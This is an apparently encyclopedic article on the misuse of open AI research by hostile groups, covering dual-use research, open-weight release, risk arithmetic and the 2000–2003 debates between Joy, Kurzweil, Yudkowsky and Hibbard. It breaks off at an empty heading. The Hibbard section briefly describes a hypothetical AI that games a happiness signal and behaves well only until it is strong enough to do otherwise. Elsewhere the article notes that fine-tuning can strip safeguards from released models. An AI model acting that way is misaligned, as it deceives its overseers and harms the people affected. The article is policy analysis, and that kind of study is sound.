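# Misuse of Open AI Research by Hostile Ideological Groups

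## Background on dual-use AI research and hostile groups

AI researchers publish much of their work, and some companies release finished systems that anyone can download for free. Since about 2000, some futurists, scientists and security analysts have feared that a state, movement or cult with a violent ideology could use this work to cause mass harm. Others have replied that such groups lack the skill, or that secrecy would hinder defenders more than attackers. The dispute bears on every laboratory's decision about how much of each finished piece of work to publish, if any.

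### Dual-use research

Dual-use research produces results that can be used for both good and harm. The idea became well established in biology. In its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), the World Health Organization (WHO) applies the term to work that scientists do for peaceful purposes but that others could deliberately use to harm the health of people, animals, plants or the environment. WHO adds that the same principles hold in other sciences.

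One of WHO's case studies is the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people and which American scientists rebuilt in 2005. Their work helped explain why that strain was so deadly, which is useful in preparing for the next pandemic. It also showed that a laboratory could recreate a pathogen that no longer existed in nature.

A well-known example from AI is MegaSyn, software that Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a firm in Raleigh, North Carolina, used to look for new drugs while avoiding dangerous side effects. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the organisers of a meeting on chemical and biological weapons asked the firm to speak about how someone might misuse such software. The firm's chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a colleague, Fabio Urbina, then tried using MegaSyn to look for poisons instead, on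 a computer only, and it worked. The software already contained the harmful knowledge because keeping a medicine safe requires knowing what poisons people.

Biologists can at least list the experiments that worry them. The US rules of 2012 and 2014 covered 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment, according to the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. In July 2026, the US government went further and barred federal funding for work with biological agents that aims at any of seven outcomes, such as easier transmission, where the consequences for society could be serious (United States Government, 2026). It exempted purely computational research unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part, and promised a group of officials to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

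AI research is much harder to sort in this way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explained in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that basic AI research rarely has a particular application. Researchers in deep learning (training many-layered networks on data) or reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) look for general solutions to learning problems, so their results can help with both medical scans and weapons. Bostrom allowed for exceptions such as the code for an autonomous weapon, which nobody he knew of was proposing to publish. But for most of the field, a rule against publishing anything with a dangerous use would forbid nearly everything. The alternative is to judge each finished system by what it can do. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) accordingly refers to a model's capabilities,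 where the American rules referred to research.

### Hostile groups and their motives

A hostile group is a state, organisation, movement or lone actor that intends serious harm to others. Ideological misuse is harmful use of AI to advance a political or religious cause. It differs from crime committed for profit and from accidents, which involve no hostile intent. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, gives an example of an accident in which a developer trains a released model further on harmless data and unintentionally weakens its safety training.

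Which defences work depends partly on motive. Better engineering prevents accidents. An extortionist needs living victims who can pay, and needs to stay free to spend the money, so the threat of arrest helps deter the crime, as does making it unprofitable. Governments have much less to threaten a group with if it wants mass death or expects a reward in heaven or a place in history. The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Defenders against such groups have to keep the means of attack out of reach or catch the plot early, and limit the damage if both fail.

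Few violent groups fit that description, though. Most want recruits, territory or an audience. Writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the US Military Academy's terrorism research centre, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin treat terrorism as a form of communication and point out that a group can lose standing with its own supporters by relying on machine-made material. They also think that cyberattacks by hostile states and organised criminals are potentially a far greater danger, in both likelihood and impact, than terrorism aided by generative AI. A hostile state has much more money than a cult, but it also has cities and a government to lose, so the threat of retaliation can restrain it. The groups hardest to deter have generally had the fewest means. Much of the argument over publishing AI research is about whether it gives those groups capabilities they have lacked.

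### Three routes to a harmful system

A hostile group that wants to use AI to cause harm can build a system from published research, modify one that someone else has released, or gain control of an existing project.

Building a model is the most expensive option. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), leading general-purpose models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Most of that money pays for things a paper cannot supply, mainly computing power and experienced staff. Bostrom notes that ideas also spread when staff and interns move between laboratories, which suggests that someone who only reads papers misses some of the practical knowledge. A rich state can overcome these obstacles. A small group could build a weaker or narrower model, which might be enough depending on the harm it intends.

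Someone who modifies an existing model does not have to pay for its original training. The usual method is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. Tse and colleagues group the possible users of a downloadable model by their resources. Ordinary users leave the model unchanged and rely on tricks and tools that others have published. Skilled developers can alter a model with public tools on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build larger systems around it. The best-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to the original developer's. Even running the largest models takes substantial hardware. But ordinary users can benefit from the work of more capable groups, because one competent team can remove a model's safeguards and post the result for others to download.

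A hostile group can gain control of an AI project through infiltration, theft or coercion, and a government can take over a company on its own soil. The project then supplies the computing power, the data and most of the knowledge. The group needs a few people in the right positions, or the power to command those already there. Publication matters least on this route, and secrecy can even make the route more attractive, because if only two or three laboratories hold the strongest systems, each becomes a more valuable target. Stealing a model's parameters also makes it possible to modify a model that was never publicly released.

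| Route | People | Knowledge | Computing power | Data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build from published research | A large specialist team for a leading model | Published methods and unpublished know-how | Very large for a leading model, less for a narrow one | A vast general collection | Months to years |
| Modify a released system | From one skilled developer to a professional team | Public tools, some engineering skill | One machine for many models, far more for the largest | A small, specific set | Much shorter than building |
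| Gain control of a project | A few insiders, or a state with power over the staff | How the organisation works and how to run its system | The project's own | The project's own | Hard to predict |

### Degrees of openness

Developers can release AI systems with different degrees of openness. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels, from systems that outsiders cannot access to systems whose components are all public. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) later called the common framing of open versus closed a false dichotomy. Bostrom distinguishes several dimensions of openness, because a laboratory can publish its algorithms while withholding information about its data, capabilities or goals.

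Ideas spread in conversation, so they are the hardest part of AI research to restrict, but they are also the least usable on their own. A paper adds the method and results, though its readers still have to redo the engineering. Published code saves much of that work, but reproducing a large model also takes data and computing power. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can run and modify the model without paying to train it, provided they have the hardware.

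Models of this kind are called open-weight. Their developers usually don't release the training code or data, so the models are far more useful to a group that wants to modify a system than to one that wants to build its own. Open-weight models trail the leading proprietary ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

A developer cannot take back model weights after releasing them. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which puts off many casual users, but as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, a motivated person can still find a copy elsewhere. The developer also can no longer see how people use the model.

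Access through a service avoids both problems because the model stays on the developer's computers, and users only send requests and get answers. Researchers call the deliberate use of this arrangement structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that it lets the developer enforce rules, monitor use and cut a user off. A hostile group can still try to misuse a hosted model, but the company that runs it can monitor the group's requests. The protection is imperfect because some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models, and Tse and colleagues warn that customers can override safeguards that way too.

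Openness also helps defenders in the same way. Outside researchers can look for flaws in a model they have a copy of, and security teams can adapt it and run it on their own machines without waiting for a supplier. According to Tse and colleagues, the net effect depends on whether defenders adapt faster than the models improve and spread to people who would misuse them.

### Intent, capability and access

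To judge a threat, analysts have to consider a group's intent, capability and access. Intent is what the group wants to do, capability is what its people, money and organisation allow it to do, and access is whether it can get the particular system, material or information that the plan needs. The chance of a successful attack is roughly the chance that the group has the intent, times the chance that it has the capability given that intent, times the chance that it gains access given both. If any one of these is close to zero, so is the chance of success. Al-Qaeda, for example, had the intent and spent heavily on chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s, but Glazzard and colleagues find that it never showed a serious operational capability.

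WHO defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so an unlikely harm can still be a serious risk if it is large enough. The probability can also grow with the number of groups. If each of *N* groups has an independent chance *p* of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For a hypothetical hundred groups, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance per year, the chance of at least one success is about 9.5 per cent in a year and about 63 per cent over ten years.

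That sum depends on the groups' chances of success being independent. Suppose the one-in-a-thousand figure mostly reflects doubt about whether small groups can do this at all. If there is a 1 per cent chance that they can, and each would then have a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in a year, the figure for a single group is still one in a thousand. But the chance that any of the hundred succeeds in that year is now only about 1 per cent, because they would most likely all fail for the same reason. Anyone who multiplies a small probability by a large number of groups therefore has to say how much of the doubt is about whether any group can succeed, and how much is about whether a particular group will.

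Publication can remove an obstacle for many groups at once. When a model's weights are released without restriction, every group can get them, and the developer cannot exclude particular ones. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what is already possible with other available tools. If a group could already get the same help elsewhere, one more release adds little, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small additions can add up over a series of releases. Tse and colleagues also consider society's resilience, so the same model may be tolerable in a country with good defences and too dangerous in one without them.

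*Beyond the Binary* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but cautions against taking this as evidence of safety. That goes slightly too far, because years without a disaster are some evidence about the groups and models of those years, though much weaker evidence about stronger models. Glazzard and colleagues worry instead about exaggerating the threat. They warn that money and attention spent on imagined catastrophes can't go toward preventing attacks with the knives and vehicles that terrorists actually use, and note that fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

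### The setting of the early debate

Much of the early argument about AI and hostile groups took place on two email discussion lists. The Extropians list brought together futurists who hoped that technology would overcome human limits, and many of them also wrote to SL4, a list for more radical prospects. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. By October of that year, Brian Atkins was posting to the Extropians list as its director. The institute's aim was Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI that its makers design to be benevolent towards humans. The expected starting point was a seed AI, a program able to improve its own design until it surpasses humans. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) suggested that AIs might pass the human level "very quickly by the standards of human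 timescales". List members called this a hard takeoff, a rise from roughly human to far superhuman AI too fast for society to react. The prospect made every argument on the lists about terrorists and cults more serious, because a single group that built the first seed AI might leave nobody else time to respond. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had already proposed in a widely read essay that scientists give up the most dangerous research.

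## Ban, regulate or leave alone: policies proposed from 2000 to 2003

Joy's essay came out in Wired in April 2000. He had been the main designer of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, so readers could hardly dismiss him as an enemy of technology. Over the next three years, his critics proposed most of the policies that governments and companies still argue about. Some wanted to ban only the most dangerous applications or to regulate AI, while others wanted to leave researchers alone and help the safest project finish first.

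### Knowledge-enabled mass destruction

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) wrote about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building materials and machines atom by atom) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. Twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction had been hard to make because nuclear programmes needed scarce materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological programmes tended to be large. Joy thought that the new technologies would need neither big facilities nor rare materials, and that "knowledge alone will enable the use of them". He called the danger knowledge-enabled mass destruction.

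Joy expected it for two reasons. He thought that by 2030 computers would probably be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which would let anyone do advanced design work. He also expected the products to copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered virus or a self-copying machine can spread from a single release, so the damage no longer depends on the size of the group behind it. Joy had raised the same worry in an October 1999 speech, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences printed the next year. In that speech, *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, Joy (2000) said that technologies small and portable enough for small groups to use were inherently harder to control.

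In Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), an interview from the same month as the essay, Joy said that commercial companies did not worry him. He thought society might manage, with difficulty, even if a large number of them had disastrous technology in their laboratories. But he found it inconceivable for everyone in the world to have it, because then "crazy people" would have it too. He also thought attackers had an advantage over defenders, just as a burglar only has to find one house on the street with a broken alarm, while each owner needs an alarm that works.

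Joy's main fear about intelligent machines in the essay was that robots would replace humanity, and his argument about small groups applied best to genetics. But he wanted to restrain all three fields, and both Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard, a later participant in the debate, responded to him as someone who wanted to stop AI.

Much of Joy's argument depends on the claim that knowledge alone is enough to do harm. He told Salon that people with powerful computers would be able to manufacture whatever they could design, but he gave little support for this. Someone with the design of a pathogen still needs equipment, materials and practical skill. The gap between design and product is narrower in AI, where both are software, but even there Joy's description fits a downloadable model much better than a research paper.

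### What relinquishment would involve

Joy arrived at relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives. He thought defensive shields would fail or do harm of their own. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objected that nothing could stop such a system from attacking the biosphere itself. He also rejected escape into space, which would leave most people behind and might take humanity's problems along. The remaining option was to limit the development of the most dangerous technologies, which meant limiting the search for some kinds of knowledge.

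Joy's precedent was the unilateral US decision to abandon biological weapons. By his account, officials had realised that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but that others, including terrorists, could then copy them easily. A country that developed them first would therefore be arming its own enemies. The same reasoning applies to publishing AI research whenever a result is hard to produce but easy to copy.

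Joy admitted that checking compliance would be hard. Nuclear inspectors could measure radioactivity, and military nuclear work was reasonably separate from civilian work, but companies were developing the new technologies for ordinary markets. Joy therefore wanted inspections similar to those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering computer networks as well as buildings. Companies would lose some secrecy and individuals some privacy. Scientists would adopt a code of conduct similar to the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it, even if they suffered greatly for doing so.

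In the Salon interview, Joy added that society would have to restrict people's actions, the information or the tools. One way to restrict information was a patent that the government did not publish, which would let a company own a discovery about a virus without telling everyone how it worked. Joy acknowledged that nobody can obey a patent they are not allowed to read, and said the idea reminded him of Kafka.

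The precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. The convention has no inspection system, and negotiations to add one collapsed in 2001. The American decision shows that a government may give up a weapon when it sees that copies would threaten its own people, but not that rivals will follow or that anyone can check whether they have.

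Max More, a philosopher who led the Extropy Institute, argued in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He therefore saw no way to stop every company, government and hidden group from working on the new technologies. He thought voluntary relinquishment was a utopian fantasy and forcing it on people would be a "frightening dystopia". Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* that people cannot agree whether cars have been good for society on balance, yet Joy wanted them to judge technologies in advance. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Joy only needed people to judge whether a technology could let a few people kill a great many, not to weigh all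 its effects.

### Narrow bans

The inventor Ray Kurzweil had prompted Joy's worries in a conversation in a hotel bar in 1998. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed that the dangers were real and said that he often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible, but he disagreed with Joy about how much to give up. He thought that nobody could abandon a field as broad as nanotechnology, because the long trend towards smaller components was leading there and many separate projects were contributing to it. He argued that a broad ban would also deny treatments to people with cancer and other diseases, and would push the work underground, where "less stable, less responsible practitioners", such as terrorists, would have a monopoly on the expertise.

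He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up particular designs but continue working on the rest of the field. His main example came from the Foresight Institute, Drexler's organisation, which had proposed that nanotechnologists should not build anything able to copy itself in a natural environment. Another rule would forbid self-copying machines that carry their own complete instructions. In a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, each machine has to get its instructions from a secure central server, so the machines stop multiplying if the server stops sending them.

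Such rules bind only people willing to follow them, and a hostile group would build the machine with the instructions inside. Kurzweil therefore added oversight by regulators, computer-assisted surveillance by the police and technical defences against each kind of threat. A narrow ban still leaves the forbidden design to outlaws, but unlike a broad ban, it lets lawful researchers keep working in the surrounding field, so they know enough to build defences.

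Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up. People had once feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but he put the damage at well under 0.1 per cent of the benefit from computers and communication links. He acknowledged that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but argued that this helped his case because society would respond much more intensely to a lethal threat. However, comparing total damage with total benefit works only when people survive each attack and learn from it. Defenders have had thousands of chances to learn from computer viruses, but they might have only one against a pathogen that spreads worldwide from a single release, and might begin after the harm was done.

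The proposal is also hard to apply to AI. Kurzweil's examples are physical machines, and inspectors can at least define a machine that copies itself outdoors. A comparable rule for AI might forbid programs that rewrite their own design, which would have outlawed the seed AI that the Singularity Institute wanted to build.

Kurzweil later made his case to Congress at a House Science Committee hearing on 9 April 2003, where members considered a bill on nanotechnology research in light of its effects on society (*The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, 2003). In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil (2003) told them that people had a moral imperative to keep pursuing knowledge because there was still so much suffering to overcome. His views were closer to Joy's than their public roles suggested, and in 2005 the two jointly criticised the publication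 of the 1918 influenza virus's genome.

### Social brakes

In another reply to Joy, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid questioned the forecast itself. They accused technological prophets of tunnel vision, or projecting a technology's progress without looking at the society around it. Their favourite example was the physicist R. M. Langer's 1940 prediction that uranium would soon heat homes and power cars. As late as 1974, experts expected the US to have about 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but cost, protest, regulation and engineering trouble helped keep the number to about 100.

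They saw the same thing happening to genetically modified food, which had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s. Protesters, regulators and shoppers then turned against it. Aventis CropScience earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, an engineered maize, but dealing with contaminated crops was costing it hundreds of millions.

Brown and Duguid also doubted that self-copying things would be as hard to stop as Joy feared. Anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings, and people can change those surroundings, as they have with hygiene and health codes to fight disease. Laboratories are in close contact, so researchers are always watching each other's work. This makes a dangerous release less likely and easier to trace, and it spreads the knowledge needed for countermeasures. That is an argument for openness, because researchers can only watch work that they can see. Where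 existing institutions were too weak, Brown and Duguid wanted new ones, like those that Americans founded in the early twentieth century and again after the atomic bomb. They warned that exaggerating a threat can also do harm by making civil liberties look like a luxury.

These restraints work on organisations that need customers, permits or colleagues. Shoppers could ruin the market for StarLink, but a cult making a weapon doesn't depend on sales. Brown and Duguid partly acknowledged this in a footnote about Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician whose bombs killed three people. They wrote that individuals who cut themselves off from social networks can be a significant threat, "though hardly to society as a whole". Joy argued that technology would let such individuals threaten all of society, and Brown and Duguid don't answer that argument in the footnote. They also thought that Joy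 feared technologies getting out of control more than he feared people misusing them deliberately, but his remarks about "crazy people" suggest that he feared both.

Their own forecast underestimated AI. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from building a machine with the learning ability, language or common sense of a five-year-old, and they cited a poll at a robotics conference in 2000 where experts rated the chance of robots displacing humans at zero out of five. Machines now converse fluently and learn from huge amounts of text, so tunnel vision can evidently lead to underestimates as well as exaggerations.

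### Who gains from a ban

Yudkowsky addressed the same question for AI in the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*. He called AI a catalytic technology, meaning one that changes everything once anybody has it. A ban on cloning can succeed by keeping cloning rare, but a ban on AI would have to stop anyone on Earth from ever building it.

Yudkowsky objected that Joy's call for "we" to relinquish AI assumes a unity that humanity doesn't have. If people could agree on that, he argued, they could more easily end world hunger. As a test case, he suggested first getting the whole planet to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. He thought the most anyone could achieve was a ban in the US and most other countries. Computers would keep improving and bring AI within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of factions, then of "a lone hacker in a basement". Eventually,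 AI might arise by accident.

Yudkowsky feared that a ban would leave only dangerous people doing AI research. If society outlawed the research or treated it as irresponsible, the leading project at any given time would be much more likely to belong to a fringe group or a rogue state, which would care less about making AI benevolent. A ban would also take projects out of public view and stop academics from spreading ideas about safety. Joy had the opposite concern, that open research would help dangerous people.

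He explained the appeal of bans by writing that people who find every risk of extinction equally unacceptable may prefer a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all risk, with a 95 per cent chance of facing a 90 per cent risk, to the certainty of facing a 20 per cent risk. The first option carries a total risk of 85.5 per cent. If a successful ban removes the risk, a failed one leaves a 90 per cent risk, and having no ban means a 20 per cent risk, then a ban is safer only if its chance of holding everywhere is above about 78 per cent.

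The result depends heavily on the two risk figures, which Yudkowsky made up for illustration. If the risk without a ban were 60 per cent, a one-in-three chance of success would be enough. The calculation also treats a ban that eventually fails as worthless. Yudkowsky did not expect delay to help, because better computers would make AI easier to build but no easier to make safe. He was right about the computers, but a delay might also give more people time to work on safety.

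Another difficulty is that his sequence puts governments first and the lone hacker near the end, so a state with money and laboratories would be the most likely to benefit from a poorly enforced ban. A cult would take the lead only if the ban had stopped nearly every government and company but not the cult. That could happen if AI became cheap enough to build in secret. Until then, a ban strong enough to hold back the richest states would probably stop most small groups too.

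### Rules from a legislature

Yudkowsky was almost as hostile to regulation. He expected legislators to choose rules that sounded safe, such as unbreakable commands modelled on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. He thought such rules assumed that an AI would naturally want to dominate and that its makers had to restrain it. In his view, if an AI ever stopped wanting to be friendly, its makers had already failed.

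Even a correct theory would be hard to turn into law. Yudkowsky compared it to requiring programmers to write modular code, which is code divided into clean, separate parts. Those who understand the idea will do it anyway, and the rest will write something that only looks modular. He did not believe anyone could write a law that would guarantee a safe AI if developers obeyed it and that would also let a court check whether they had. A review board would help only if at least one of the leading projects was less competent than the board, and it would interfere with all the others. He preferred informal pressure from people able to judge how well a project was doing.

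His alternative was selective support, which meant choosing the technology you want to come first and speeding it up. Supporters don't need to win political power before they get results, and each additional supporter contributes something. The Singularity Institute was following this plan by starting its own Friendly AI project, publishing its theory and trying to persuade other projects to adopt it.

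Selective support is meant to defend against hostile groups by helping a favoured project build advanced AI before they do. This works if the first advanced AI can protect everyone from later ones and if its builders are both able and well-meaning. Yudkowsky trusted that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were also the most likely to handle safety well. But a brilliant researcher can work for a bad cause or a careless employer. A hostile group can also use the same strategy to support a project it favours. And the favoured project's publications on building AI may help its rivals as much as its publications on safety do.

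### The owners of the largest computers

In May 2003, Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, attacked this trust in researchers. He argued in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003; SIAI was the Singularity Institute) that the organisations paying for AI would decide what it valued. Corporations would build it for profit, and governments for political and military power. Well-meaning individuals might produce the breakthrough ideas, but wealthy organisations would read, buy or seize them. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on $5 billion computers, while researchers had $5,000 machines on their desks. He wanted a public movement strong enough to make elected governments regulate those organisations.

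The argument continued for weeks on SL4. Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, set out three choices: prohibit AI, allow it without regulation, or allow it and regulate it. He agreed with Yudkowsky that prohibition was technically impossible, and he thought it politically unlikely too, because people would want the wealth that AI created. But he also thought that voters would never accept unregulated AI once machines began to surprise them, and that without regulation unsafe AI was almost certain. He therefore favored regulation, which he called the best of a set of bad alternatives, but he did not want it to start yet because rules would only get in the way while nobody was close to real intelligence.

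Hibbard rejected the objection that outlaws would overtake projects that obeyed the rules. He argued that a secret project would have to hide its large computers, network connections and skilled staff, while lawful projects could share the resources of major companies and of a government with a budget of about $2.3 trillion a year, perhaps through an effort like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. This is a good answer for small groups, at least while AI needs resources that are hard to hide. Hibbard admitted that countries without regulation were "a disturbing problem". He hoped that non-democracies would keep disappearing, that democracies would learn to work together, and that democracies' greater wealth would let them build safe AI first. The hope about non-democracies has not come true, since China is now one of the two leading powers in AI.

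Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would improve the odds. Hibbard answered on 29 May with a draft covering any machine that could learn and perform at least 10<sup>15</sup> mathematical operations a second, about 25 times the speed of a leading supercomputer of the day. Such a machine would have to start with human happiness as its only goal, and it would recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language. Hibbard acknowledged that he had no experience of regulation or law enforcement, and expected professionals to improve the draft.

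He offered two ways to enforce the limit. Under the strict one, only a government project could build learning machines above the limit, with exemptions for harmless uses. Under the looser one, the government would also license outside projects and place inspectors in their design teams. Because there are few chip factories, manufacturers could build a control into every powerful chip that would shut the chip down if it was in a large, uncertified cluster. Police would recruit informers among AI designers, and a treaty body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would coordinate inspections between countries.

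Yudkowsky objected to the goal itself, replying that an AI told to maximise signs of happiness could drug everyone or replace them with vast numbers of tiny smiling mannequins, and that it would behave well until it was strong enough to do so. Hibbard answered that a truly intelligent machine would learn over a lifetime that happiness involves family, freedom and useful work, among other things, just as a baby's liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. But a machine can understand what people mean by happiness and still pursue the signal that its makers rewarded. Yudkowsky had predicted plausible rules that could fail disastrously, and the draft was a fair example of one.

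The enforcement plan does not depend on that rule, though. Governments could license large computers and inspect their use without having a theory of safe goals. This half of the proposal is more useful for keeping AI away from hostile groups, and it does not rely on secrecy. Hibbard had observed in an earlier reply that nobody had kept important algorithms secret for long, and he also made a case for open-source AI. If the ideas will spread anyway, hardware is easier to control.

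Regulating hardware has its own problems, some of which Hibbard listed as "wild cards". In one, Saddam Hussein buys a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hires brilliant designers to build an unsafe AI in a remote part of Kazakhstan. At the speed Sony advertised, about six billion operations a second each, the consoles would together have exceeded Hibbard's limit, but each chip was too slow for the built-in control to apply. Hibbard also expected ordinary chip technology to stop improving at about 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second. By 2025, a single high-end gaming graphics card could perform more than 10<sup>15</sup>, at low precision. A fixed limit would by then have applied to some home computers, and officials would have had to inspect homes or raise the limit. Raising it would have let small groups use machines that the original rule reserved for licensed projects.

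The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought the whole disagreement was about speed. Hibbard expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, when intelligence would rise very quickly to very high levels. Voters would then have time to notice and legislators to act. He conceded that regulation would come too late in a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff was likely, so he cared most about who built the first seed AI. Neither could settle the matter with the evidence available in 2003. Hibbard's plan also relied heavily on government. It gave control of the largest machines to one of the kinds of institution he distrusted, and depended on an aggressive public movement to keep that institution honest.

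### The same arguments in 2025 and 2026

All three positions have returned in disputes over frontier AI, the most capable general models, and people now usually fear that restraint would benefit China. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an opinion article of October 2026, supports a ban. It presents a pause as achievable, despite the objection that the US and China are too afraid of falling behind to keep to one. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wants regulation. According to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, his principles for legislation include a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, the modern version of seed AI. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, would leave the companies alone. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’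 is not real conflict*, reports Johnson's view that a moratorium would make the US lose its edge over China and that AI companies can regulate themselves. This combines Yudkowsky's objection to bans with his trust in developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, challenges the claim that a moratorium would make the US lose its edge. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. If that is right, slowing the leader also slows its followers, a possibility missing from Yudkowsky's sequence of nations, factions and lone hackers. A small group with no research of its own would depend on the leaders even more.

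## Could a small hostile group build an AI? The mailing-list debate of 2000 to 2003

When Yudkowsky warned about a lone hacker in a basement, he assumed that a tiny group might build an advanced AI without a state's help. Members of the Extropians list argued about that assumption between 2000 and 2003, often sarcastically and with very few numbers. Training costs from 2025 and 2026 make it possible to judge who was closer to right.

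### The quarrel over force

In September 2000, Eugen Leitl, a list member with a Munich university address, wrote that he would "literally nuke individual facilities" if they posed a convincing threat of Armageddon. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Eugene's nuclear threat*, quoted the remark and asked how Leitl could be so sure that he knew better than the people who ran the facility. Yudkowsky expected one group to create one mind, which would determine everything else. He thought voting and laws suit repeated decisions, but this was a single engineering decision, so the best anyone could do was trust the engineer. Within the hour, he added that good intentions were not enough without competence. He did not especially want to trust whoever built the mind first, but he thought coercion would only make things worse.

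That answer works much better for careless builders than for hostile ones. Yudkowsky was willing to trust any AI programmer who had not specifically shown bad faith, and a cult that wanted mass death would have shown it.

Leitl argued in his defense that if he was wrong, some researchers who wouldn't listen would die, but if they were wrong, everyone would die, including any aliens within millions of light years. Yudkowsky replied that destroying a good project could also doom the planet, by leaving it exposed to grey goo (runaway self-copying nanomachines). He also called the proposal deliberate murder. He argued that if anyone who distrusted a technology had the right to kill the people working on it, he would have the right to kill Leitl for slowing down AI.

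Leitl accepted that mistakes would happen. He wanted second, third and fourth opinions before anyone acted, but thought that delaying the decision for too long would amount to making it. He also wanted to move as many people as possible into self-sustaining habitats away from Earth. He said the habitats would protect them from plagues and grey goo but not from a superintelligence.

Hal Finney, a programmer known for his work on encryption, listed four things that would have to happen for an AI project to end the world. The method had to produce an AI, the AI had to keep improving without hitting a bottleneck, it had to want to wipe out humanity, and it had to succeed. Finney doubted the second step in particular, because a smarter brain is also more complicated and might have more trouble improving itself. If each step had a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance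 of all four would be about 6 per cent.

Leitl could have answered that 6 per cent of six billion people is still about 375 million, far more than any research team, so Finney's doubts don't settle the matter on Leitl's own terms. Yudkowsky's point about what happens when everyone follows the rule is a better objection. Violent movements are usually certain they are right, and a rule that lets people kill based on a forecast would suit them very well.

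There was also nobody to enforce such a rule. Brian Atkins pointed out that the real world had no "Turing Police", the force that hunts illegal AIs in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. Leitl replied, "Perhaps there should be one", but said that he was no good at politics and did not expect the threat to matter for two or three decades. In another post, Atkins predicted that within 20 years at most, hackers and scientists would be inventing AIs with no police to track them down. Atkins had also forwarded a message from Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI system called Webmind. Asked about possible misuse, especially of open-source AI, Goertzel said he had no great fear of AI that turned evil by itself, but did worry about "evil humans using AI in evil ways".

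The quarrel ended when Yudkowsky noticed that Leitl's own interest was molecular circuitry, and asked whether Leitl hadn't just said that those labs should be nuked. Leitl compared the field to genetic engineering, which can save a girl from leukaemia or give her Ebola. He wanted molecular circuits for uploading (copying human minds onto computers), and admitted that they would also be very useful for superhuman AI. On 4 October, he suggested that they agree to disagree. A rule broad enough to stop the work he feared would also have stopped work he valued, which is the usual difficulty with dual-use research.

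### Religious extremists with desktop computers

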